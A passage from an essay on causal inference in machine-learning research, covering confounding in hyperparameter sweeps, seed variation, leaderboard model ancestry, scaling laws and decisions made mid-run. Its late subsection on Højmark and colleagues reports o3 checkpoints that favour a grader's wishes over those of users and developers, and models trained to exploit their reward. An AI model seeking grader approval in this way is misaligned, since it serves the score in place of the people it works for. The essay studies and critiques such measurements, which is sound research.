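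The 94% is also doubtful because the regression assumes that each increase in λ has the same effect, but nearly all the change in both L and E occurs between λ = 0 and λ = 0.2. A straight line fits this sudden step badly, and because L has a step in the same place as E, the regression attributes to L the change in E that the line misses. Putting the rounded averages from the table into the regressions gives 0.94 again. An invented measure that was 1 at λ = 0 and 0 everywhere else would score 1.00, whatever it measured. If the regression instead allowed a separate effect for each value of λ, the seven averages would leave no variation in L to analyse.

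The differences between seeds, which averaging removes, suggest that L is not the cause. At λ = 0, the standard deviation of L across seeds is about 40% of its mean, while that of E is 0.2% of its mean. If E followed L as the regression on averages implies, a run with L one standard deviation above the mean should have an error almost 50% larger than a run with L one standard deviation below it. The error may have reached a ceiling at λ = 0, which would hide such a relationship. But in another task, balancing a pole on a cart, the error fell once λ reached 0.4 while L stayed near 3, so in that task at least, λ must have reduced the error other than through L.

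A better test would lower L without using λ. Spectral normalisation might do this, because it directly limits how much a layer can stretch its input. Bhand and Joshi used it as a comparison and got an L of about 1.05, close to what the extra objective achieved. Training with it at λ = 0 and measuring E would show whether lowering L this way reduces the error, though spectral normalisation could have other side effects.

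### Architecture as the common cause

*Phase Transition Frequency as a Training-Time Predictor of Test Accuracy in ResNets* (Jithendrakumar, 2026), a study of image classifiers, has a similar problem with network size. Jithendrakumar trained networks with 18, 50 and 101 layers, starting from weights pretrained on a large image collection. Every five epochs, he measured class separability, the share of the variation in activations that lies between classes rather than within them. He then counted how often it jumped by more than 5% of its starting value in at least one layer. Across 75 runs, those with more jumps tended to have lower accuracy, but the correlation was much weaker on harder or corrupted images.

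| Test images | Mean jumps (18, 50, 101 layers) | Mean accuracy, % (18, 50, 101 layers) | Correlation, all runs | Correlation within architectures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.7, 7.7, 8.7 | 85.5, 79.6, 74.0 | −0.84 | +0.04 |
| CIFAR-100, with more classes | 0.8, 7.8, 7.8 | 56.6, 49.1, 46.2 | −0.87 | −0.26 |
| TinyImageNet, with 200 classes | 6.6, 8.2, 8.6 | 47.3, 47.3, 43.9 | −0.45 | −0.11 |
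| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.4, 7.2, 8.0 | 64.9, 65.7, 63.1 | −0.19 | −0.24 |

The last column compares only runs with the same architecture, and none of its correlations is statistically significant. With 15 or 30 runs per dataset, a moderate relationship could easily go unnoticed. Still, the strong correlations on the first two datasets come mainly from the difference between architectures. The 18-layer network had few jumps and high accuracy, and the larger ones had many jumps and lower accuracy.

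Jithendrakumar also treated depth as a number, assuming that each extra layer has the same effect. On CIFAR-100 this left a significant correlation of −0.69 between jumps and accuracy. But the number of jumps rose from 0.8 to 7.8 between 18 and 50 layers and then stopped rising, and most of the accuracy loss occurred over the same range. As with λ in the video study, a straight line cannot fit this pattern, and the part it misses is attributed to the jumps. He does not claim that the CIFAR-100 result survives the stricter comparison within architectures.

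He concludes that the count is a useful warning sign during ordinary training but not under a change of data. The table suggests that the correlation between jumps and accuracy weakened on corrupted images because the architectures hardly differed in accuracy there, though their jump counts still differed greatly. On TinyImageNet, even the smallest network jumped often, and checking every five epochs over 50 epochs could record at most about ten jumps, so the counts had little room to differ. Neither result is much evidence on whether jumps do harm. He calls the evidence correlational and proposes penalising sudden changes in the activations to see whether accuracy improves.

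### What different seeds add

When runs differ only in their seeds, no hyperparameter can confound the comparison. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) used 40 seeds per setting to study why some runs learn faster than others. Throughout training, they recorded 14 summary statistics of the weights, such as norms and variances, and they fitted a hidden Markov model to these statistics. The model assigns each checkpoint to one of a few states and estimates how likely a run is to move from one state to another.

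In small transformers learning modular addition, some runs went directly from the starting state to the state with low error on unseen examples, while others passed through extra states. Hu and colleagues call a state a detour if some runs skip it and time spent in it is correlated with slower learning. The share of checkpoints that runs spent in each state accounted for 97.7% of the variation in when they learned the task.

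That figure partly reflects immortal time bias, because runs that learn late have more time to spend in the states that come before learning. Hu and colleagues say they are not forecasting learning from earlier checkpoints. Some other property of the initial weights could also cause both the detour and the slower learning.

They then changed the training set-up. Adding LayerNorm and using smaller batches made the networks learn modular addition about 30 times faster, and the detours disappeared. In an image classifier, removing two features that stabilise training had the opposite effect. Of the 40 runs, 12 entered a detour and learned after about 7,300 steps on average, while most took a fast route and learned after about 3,500. The set-up therefore affects both the detours and the speed of learning, but it may affect each separately, so these experiments don't show that the detours cause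 the delay.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, combined evidence across seeds with interventions on the trained networks. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses, with 15 runs for each of 18 combinations of depth, width and weight decay. Every training string was either properly nested, like "(())", or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so a network could succeed by checking the nesting or just by counting. Strings such as "())(", which have equal numbers in the wrong order, reveal which rule it learned. Even with identical hyperparameters, changing only the initial weights or only the data order could change accuracy on these strings by more than 90 percentage points.

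Some attention heads distinguished positions where the nesting had been broken from those where it had not. Li and colleagues looked for these heads using only ordinary strings, on which all the networks did almost perfectly. Of the two- and three-layer networks with such a head, 96% mostly followed the nesting rule on the revealing strings. The relationship also held among networks with the same depth and weight decay, wherever those networks differed enough in the rule they learned.

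They compared how well the heads and the hyperparameters predicted whether a network had learned nesting. They scored each predictor by the chance that it ranks a network that learned nesting above one that did not.

| Predictor | New networks, settings already seen | New networks, settings not seen before |
|---|---|---|
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Presence of a nesting head | 0.85 | 0.73 |

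Hyperparameters were more useful for prediction when the researchers had already seen other networks trained with the same ones. For an unfamiliar combination, predictions from the hyperparameters were close to chance (0.5), but the heads still helped. A measure can therefore be useful for prediction even if a sweep cannot show that it is a cause.

To test causation, Li and colleagues made every head attend equally to all earlier positions. This made networks worse at applying the nesting rule if their nesting heads consistently attended to broken positions, but better if the heads' focus depended on how the string ended. Disabling heads one at a time gave the same result more weakly. The second type of head therefore predicted the nesting rule while working against it. Li and colleagues suggest that these heads may be a by-product of learning to check nesting, or may malfunction on unfamiliar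 strings.

In a second task, Li and colleagues examined 79 transformers that turned English statements into questions and differed essentially only in their random seeds. The presence of an attention head that attended to the main verb's auxiliary, such as "does", predicted whether a network would form questions by grammatical structure or by moving the first auxiliary. Disabling these heads changed the networks' preference between these rules by less than one percentage point on average. Li and colleagues regard such a null result as weak evidence against a mechanism, because backup components may take over.

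Biderman and colleagues cite this study as having "confirmed a link" between attention patterns and behaviour. The patterns did predict behaviour across many networks, but the interventions support a causal role for only one of the three kinds of head. The interventions were made on trained networks, so they do not show whether any of these heads helped a network learn its rule.

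## Released models and one-off runs that nobody randomised

Developers of the largest models usually train each one only once, and they choose many settings together and deliberately, unlike an experimenter running a planned sweep. Anyone who later compares the models has to separate the effect of one choice from the effects of the others.

### A method with no effect

Suppose that 100 training runs have high budgets and 100 have low budgets, and that some teams use a new method that has no effect on success. Better-funded teams are more eager to try it, so 80 of the high-budget runs use it and 20 of the low-budget runs do. With or without the method, 70% of high-budget runs and 30% of low-budget runs succeed.

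| Budget | Successes with the method | Successes without it |
|---|---|---|
| High | 56 of 80 (70%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Low | 6 of 20 (30%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| All runs | 62 of 100 (62%) | 38 of 100 (38%) |

In the last row, the method appears to raise the success rate by 24 percentage points. Comparing only runs with the same budget, which statisticians call stratifying, removes the whole gap.

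If nobody had recorded the budgets, an analyst would see only the last row. The E-value, which the epidemiologists Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017, measures how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to produce such a gap by itself. Suppose the confounder is *a* times as common among runs with the method as among runs without it, and that it multiplies the chance of success by *b*. It can then inflate the ratio of the two success rates by a factor of at most

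*ab*/(*a* + *b* − 1).

If *a* and *b* are equal, the value at which this limit reaches the observed ratio R is

E = R + √(R(R − 1)).

Here R is 62/38, or about 1.63, so the E-value is about 2.65. A confounder with *a* and *b* both equal to 2 could inflate the ratio by a factor of at most 1.33, which would leave a true ratio of at least 1.22.

A confounder can explain the whole gap even if its association with either the method or success is weaker than the E-value, provided the other association is strong enough. High budgets are four times as common among runs with the method, and they multiply the chance of success by 2.33. Confounding by budget could therefore produce a ratio of up to 1.75, which is enough to explain the whole gap even though 2.33 is below the E-value of 2.65. The E-value also doesn't account for sampling error. If the 200 runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval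 for the ratio starts at about 1.22, and the E-value for that lower end is 1.73.

An E-value cannot show whether such a confounder exists. That depends on what else could differ between the runs, and large training runs can differ in many ways. An E-value of 2.65 would be more reassuring if the analyst had already adjusted for budget, data and team, because a hidden confounder would then need that much influence beyond theirs to explain away the result.

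### What a fair comparison requires

Stratifying by budget works in this example because three conditions hold. The first is exchangeability, which means that among runs with the same budget, those with and without the method would have succeeded equally often if all of them had used it, and equally often if none had. This would fail if more skilled teams were more likely to adopt the method, because runs with the method would then tend to come from more skilled teams than runs without it, even at the same budget.

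Positivity means each budget group contains both runs with the method and runs without it. If all 100 high-budget runs had used the method, there would be no data on how high-budget runs do without it. An analyst could extrapolate from the low-budget runs, but the answer would then depend on how they extrapolated. The difficulty grows quickly with the number of confounders. Ten yes-or-no settings have 1,024 combinations, and most of them contain no runs because developers copy each other's recipes.

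Consistency requires that "using the method" mean the same thing in every run, or at least that any differences not affect the outcome. Public descriptions of models are often too coarse to establish this. Two models labelled "chat" may differ in training data and procedure, and two models of the same size may differ in depth and width. Comparing models by such labels estimates the effect of a mixture of interventions, rather than of any one intervention a developer could choose.

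Models can also share ancestry, which makes them less informative than the same number of independent runs. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking by benchmark scores. Many entries were fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. Treating them as independent makes results look too precise and gives the most popular families too much influence.

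A standard formula from survey statistics shows how large the loss can be. Suppose that 200 models come from four base models, 50 from each, and that half of the variation in their scores lies between the bases. Their average score is then about as precise as the average of

200/(1 + 49 × 0.5) ≈ 8

independent models. Ancestry is also a confounder if people who use a certain fine-tuning method tend to start from a certain base.

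But shared ancestry can also help, because comparing models fine-tuned from the same base removes confounding from everything that happened before fine-tuning, including choices the base model's developer never disclosed. This is much like comparing siblings to remove differences between families. An analyst still has to explain why different people fine-tuned the same base in different ways.

### Scaling laws from public models

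A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size or the computation used to train it. Developers normally fit one by training models of several sizes with the same recipe. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, instead used existing models. Their main sample had 77 base models in 21 families, such as the three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, scored on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming.

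They first summarised the scores by principal components, which are weighted combinations chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three for about 97%. If S is a model's position on these components and C is the computation used to train it, they assume that

S ≈ θ log C + ν,

where each family has its own θ and ν. These two numbers absorb anything that stays the same within a family, such as a better data source. Within families, the relation between log C and the first component was close to a straight line (R² above 0.9). Performance on a harder task then follows an S-shaped curve in a weighted sum of the components, with one curve for all families.

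Ruan and colleagues usually fitted their curves to 47 models trained with no more computation than the smallest Llama 2, then tested them on 30 larger ones. The curves predicted when models would become good at tasks that earlier researchers had thought unpredictable, and were much more accurate than predictions from computation alone. The team also published its predictions in May 2024 and checked them four months later on 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion weights. The predictions held up, which is good evidence that the team had not simply fitted the curves to the models at hand.

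Prediction does not require the components to be causes. But Ruan and colleagues also make a causal claim, that programming ability drives performance on agent tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions. They base this on the large weight that the fitted curves give to a programming benchmark. The data support this claim much less well than they support the predictions. The regression estimates one weight for each of three components and converts these into weights for seven benchmarks, so it never estimates the contribution of programming separately. Developers who trained on more code may also have improved other things that help agents.

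Their results on chain-of-thought prompting, in which examples in the prompt lead the model to write out its reasoning, have a stronger basis. The researchers assigned this treatment themselves by testing the same models with and without it. They therefore measured its effect on each model experimentally, but their evidence on how that effect changes with capability is observational.

The family-specific terms also leave some confounding. If the larger models in a family had cleaner data as well as more computation, θ combines the two effects. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions ignore such variation within families, as well as contamination, where benchmark questions leak into the training data. Measured computation can also be incomplete. The researchers think Microsoft's Phi models looked unusually efficient because the measure left out the computation used to generate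 their training text.

Later work on a larger set of models suggests that the reliability of a scaling law depends on which score it predicts. Hardy and colleagues estimated how much the relation between model size and raw benchmark scores varied across benchmarks, contributors, architectures and types of model. They measured reliability as the square of the average slope divided by the sum of that square and the variance of the slopes. The result was 0.53, which means the standard deviation of the slopes was almost as large as their average, and they concluded that an average scaling law would be misleading. A similar measure gave 0.97 for a general factor estimated from individual questions. The criticism therefore applies more to scaling laws for raw scores than to those for a shared component, such as the one Ruan and colleagues used.

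The contributor who submitted a model accounted for about 9% of the variation in scores, compared with 4% for its architecture and 2% for its type. Hardy and colleagues warn against reading the 9% as the effect of particular people, because it also reflects differences in data, tuning, documentation and availability. Their adjustment treats contributors' effects as random, which normally assumes they are unrelated to model size. If better-resourced contributors submit larger models, some confounding remains. A reliability of 0.97 would not reveal it, because a biased slope can be very stable.

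### A causal graph of skills

In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025), Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues used the same leaderboard to ask whether improving one skill improves another. They argued that earlier analyses, including that of Ruan and colleagues, did not properly control for the base model. The leaderboard listed scores for 4,576 models on six benchmarks. Its base-model column often named another fine-tuned model, so the researchers inferred the original base from names, architectures and sizes, which they could do for 3,360 models.

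Their method assumes that a few hidden skills determine the benchmark scores, and that these skills affect each other in a fixed order:

z₁ = ε₁

z₂ = *a*z₁ + ε₂

z₃ = *b*z₁ + *c*z₂ + ε₃

The sources of variation ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ should be independent or nearly independent. The strengths *a*, *b* and *c* may differ between base models, but skills must produce scores in the same way in all of them. Under these and some technical conditions, researchers can use the differences between base models to recover the skills and their order, though each recovered skill may still have earlier ones mixed into it. The researchers chose the version of each skill that most closely matched a single benchmark.

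The model fitted well for four base models, two versions of Llama and two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which together had more than 1,500 fine-tuned descendants. The fit was best when a fifth base model was left out. In the graph, general reasoning affects instruction-following, which affects advanced mathematics. If the graph is right, training a model to follow instructions should also improve its mathematics.

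Fixing the base model removes confounding by the original training but not by the fine-tuning recipe. Suppose some contributors train on both instructions and mathematics problems, while others train on neither. Scores for the two skills will rise together even if neither skill affects the other. In the equations, this would make ε₂ and ε₃ dependent, and the method works only if that dependence is small.

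Jin and colleagues therefore ran an experiment, training four base models on the instructions from IFEval, the instruction-following benchmark, with answers written by GPT-4.

| Base model | IFEval before | IFEval after | Mathematics before | Mathematics after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% | 50% | 23% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36% | 55% | 29% | 32% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12% | 50% | 5% | 5% |
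| Gemma-2-9B | 16% | 63% | 13% | 12% |

Mathematics scores improved in the two Qwen models but not in Llama-3-8B or Gemma. The graph did not cover Gemma, and Jin and colleagues point out that its fitted link from instruction-following to mathematics was weaker for Llama. The training used IFEval's own instructions, so the rise in IFEval scores overstates any general improvement at following instructions. Even Qwen's gain in mathematics may come from presenting answers in the required format, which the researchers suggest explains some improvements in mathematics after fine-tuning.

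In a blog post of the same title, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) added two smaller base models to the analysis. The first skill then became a trade-off between general reasoning and instruction-following, so its link to the second skill depends on which base models are included. The link from instruction-following to mathematics was more stable. They also note that the results may suffer from selection bias, since people may choose Qwen because its gains from fine-tuning are large and easy to see.

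How well a causal graph fits the data is weak evidence that the graph is correct. Hardy and colleagues compared six structures for the leaderboard data. One in which a general ability acts through separate benchmark abilities fitted almost as well as one in which general and benchmark-specific abilities are independent. Neither is the chain that Jin and colleagues proposed, but the result shows that different causal assumptions can fit the same scores almost equally well. The fine-tuning experiment is better evidence for the last link in that chain than the graph is, at least for Qwen.

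### Decisions in the middle of a run

Developers also change settings while a model trains. Biderman and colleagues note that laboratories predict how a run's loss, or training error, should fall, and use departures from the prediction to catch problems early. If the loss spikes, engineers may lower the learning rate. The treatment, here the learning rate, then depends on how the run is going, which also affects the run's outcome.

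Suppose that 100 runs have a spike and 100 do not. Engineers lower the learning rate in 80 of the runs with a spike and 20 of those without. Lowering it raises the chance of success by ten percentage points in both groups.

| Run | Successes with a lower rate | Successes with the rate unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Spike | 40 of 80 (50%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| No spike | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
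| All runs | 58 of 100 (58%) | 72 of 100 (72%) |

Across all runs, lowering the learning rate appears to do harm, because engineers mostly do it after the loss has spiked. Stratifying by spikes would remove this bias if there were only one decision to study, but earlier decisions can affect whether a spike occurs. For example, if a longer warm-up, in which the learning rate rises slowly at the start, improved success only by preventing spikes, it would appear to have no effect when runs with the same history of spikes were compared. Epidemiologists call this problem time-varying confounding. Spikes are a confounder for the later decision and a mediator for the earlier one, so an analyst who wants to estimate both effects can neither ignore spikes nor simply hold them fixed.

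Inverse-probability weighting avoids the dilemma. Each run counts in proportion to one divided by the probability of the decision that its engineers made, given what they had seen. A run with a spike and a lower learning rate has a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, and a run with a spike and an unchanged rate has a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. In the weighted data, runs with and without spikes are equally likely to have their learning rate lowered, so spikes no longer confound the decision. The weighted success rates are

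lower rate: (40 × 1.25 + 18 × 5)/200 = 70%

unchanged rate: (8 × 5 + 64 × 1.25)/200 = 60%.

This weighting recovers the true effect of ten points. When a run involves several decisions, its weight is the product of the weights for each decision, and the analyst can estimate the effect of the whole sequence, including any benefit the warm-up has because it prevents spikes. The analyst needs a record of everything that influenced both the decisions and the outcome. If engineers also looked at unrecorded gradients or acted on a correct hunch, the weights will be wrong.

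Inverse probability weighting also needs some variation in what engineers do. Suppose they lower the learning rate after every spike and never otherwise. Then the probability that a run with a spike keeps its original rate is zero, which leaves no such runs to weight. This is a failure of positivity, and more runs under the same rule would not help. A rule that engineers follow 99% of the time is almost as bad, because each exception has a weight of 100 and a handful of unusual runs can determine the answer.

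If the rule for responding to a loss spike has a numerical threshold, such as a 10% rise in the loss, an analyst could use regression discontinuity to compare runs just above and just below it. This would require many runs near the threshold and would estimate the effect of the response only for spikes of about that size. A developer with a single large run and a fixed rule cannot make this comparison.

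### The same seed on two GPUs

Even when researchers observe one run in great detail, they may not know how typical it is. In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026) trained world models, which are networks that predict how a situation will change after each possible action, on 872 games in which people landed a simulated spacecraft. A planner then used the model to choose actions. In some runs the planner's score rose, peaked and collapsed while the model's prediction error on held-out games kept falling.

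The first version of the paper examined 100 checkpoints from one run. A statistic of the model's internal state had a correlation of −0.71 with the planner's score, and the authors suggested using the statistic to choose checkpoints without testing the planner. They withdrew the claim after repeating the analysis on more runs, where the correlation ranged from −0.71 to +0.79. Both the runs that collapsed and those that did not included positive and negative correlations. The 100 checkpoints were a weaker sample than their number suggested because they all came from one run, and two quantities that drift during training will often be correlated simply because both drift.

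| Seed 12345, same data and settings | Highest smoothed score | Average of last ten checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 3080 GPU | +99.0 | −31.9 |
| RTX 5090 GPU | +168.0 | +157.6 |

The table compares two uninterrupted runs with the same seed on different graphics cards. Only one collapsed. Different cards can round numbers slightly differently, and thousands of training steps can amplify these differences, but Smolyanskiy and Shock did not identify the cause. The older card alone does not explain the collapse, because a run with another seed did not collapse on the same type of card. Two runs with the same seed can therefore make the same random choices and still end differently, so experiments that match runs by seed should also match hardware and software.

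The researchers then looked for other early warnings. They screened 108 summaries of 27 measurements in 17 runs, and none predicted collapse better than chance after correction for the number of candidates. The best candidate had a correlation of 0.82 in absolute value, but its correlation was close to zero in 12 new runs. A rescaled version of the original statistic correlated positively with the planner's score in 20 of 22 runs, but the researchers noticed this only afterwards and have not tested whether it predicts collapse.

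This is a small model on one simple game, and larger runs may be more stable. But Biderman and colleagues cite work showing that models close to acquiring an ability can fall into distinct groups that generalise differently.

### Stages of one reinforcement-learning run

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding outputs that score well. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) asked whether this teaches models to seek the approval of whatever grades them. They took checkpoints from a single reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training, and trained copies on invented documents in which the grader wanted one thing and users or developers wanted another. The checkpoints often did what the grader wanted, and later checkpoints did so more.

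The study's comparison between copies at the same checkpoint is stronger than its comparison between checkpoints. At any one checkpoint, the researchers decided what each copy would learn about the grader, so they could measure how that belief affected its behaviour. They did not assign the stage of training in the same way. Between an early checkpoint and a late one, the model received more reinforcement learning, but it also became more capable, and the mix of tasks may have changed. A more capable model might be better at absorbing facts from documents and acting on them.

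In a separate experiment, the researchers deliberately trained models to exploit their reward, and the models became much more sensitive to what they believed about graders. This supports the measure, since such training should increase that sensitivity. It also shows that one kind of training can cause reward-seeking, but not that o3's ordinary training did. Separating the effects of reinforcement learning from those of general capability would take at least one comparison run in which a model gained similar abilities under a different reward. Several runs with the same reward would show how much the trend varies.

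### What developers could record and randomise

Much of this uncertainty comes from missing records that would have been easy to keep. For every change during a run, developers could log what the engineers had seen, which options they considered, what they chose and why. A later analyst could then estimate the probability of each decision. Developers could also record each model's parent checkpoint, any models that generated its training text, and the hardware and software it used. Abandoned runs belong in the log too, because recording only successes selects runs by their outcome.

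Some decisions are easy to randomise because the engineers have no strong preference. After a loss spike, they might think that lowering the learning rate and skipping the data that preceded the spike are equally reasonable. They could then toss a coin without expecting a worse result, and the analyst would know the exact probability of each decision. If the engineers prefer one option, they could randomise so that it is chosen with 90% probability. That restores positivity, but it takes about 2.8 times as many decisions as an even split to reach the same precision.

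A single run has few such decisions, and each affects the ones that follow, so most of the evidence would have to come from the many smaller runs that developers train along the way. For the largest run, forking is more informative. If a run of 100,000 steps had ten spikes, developers could fork it at each one and train for 500 steps with the other response, which would add 5% to the computation. Continuing one or two of the forks for longer would show whether any difference lasts.
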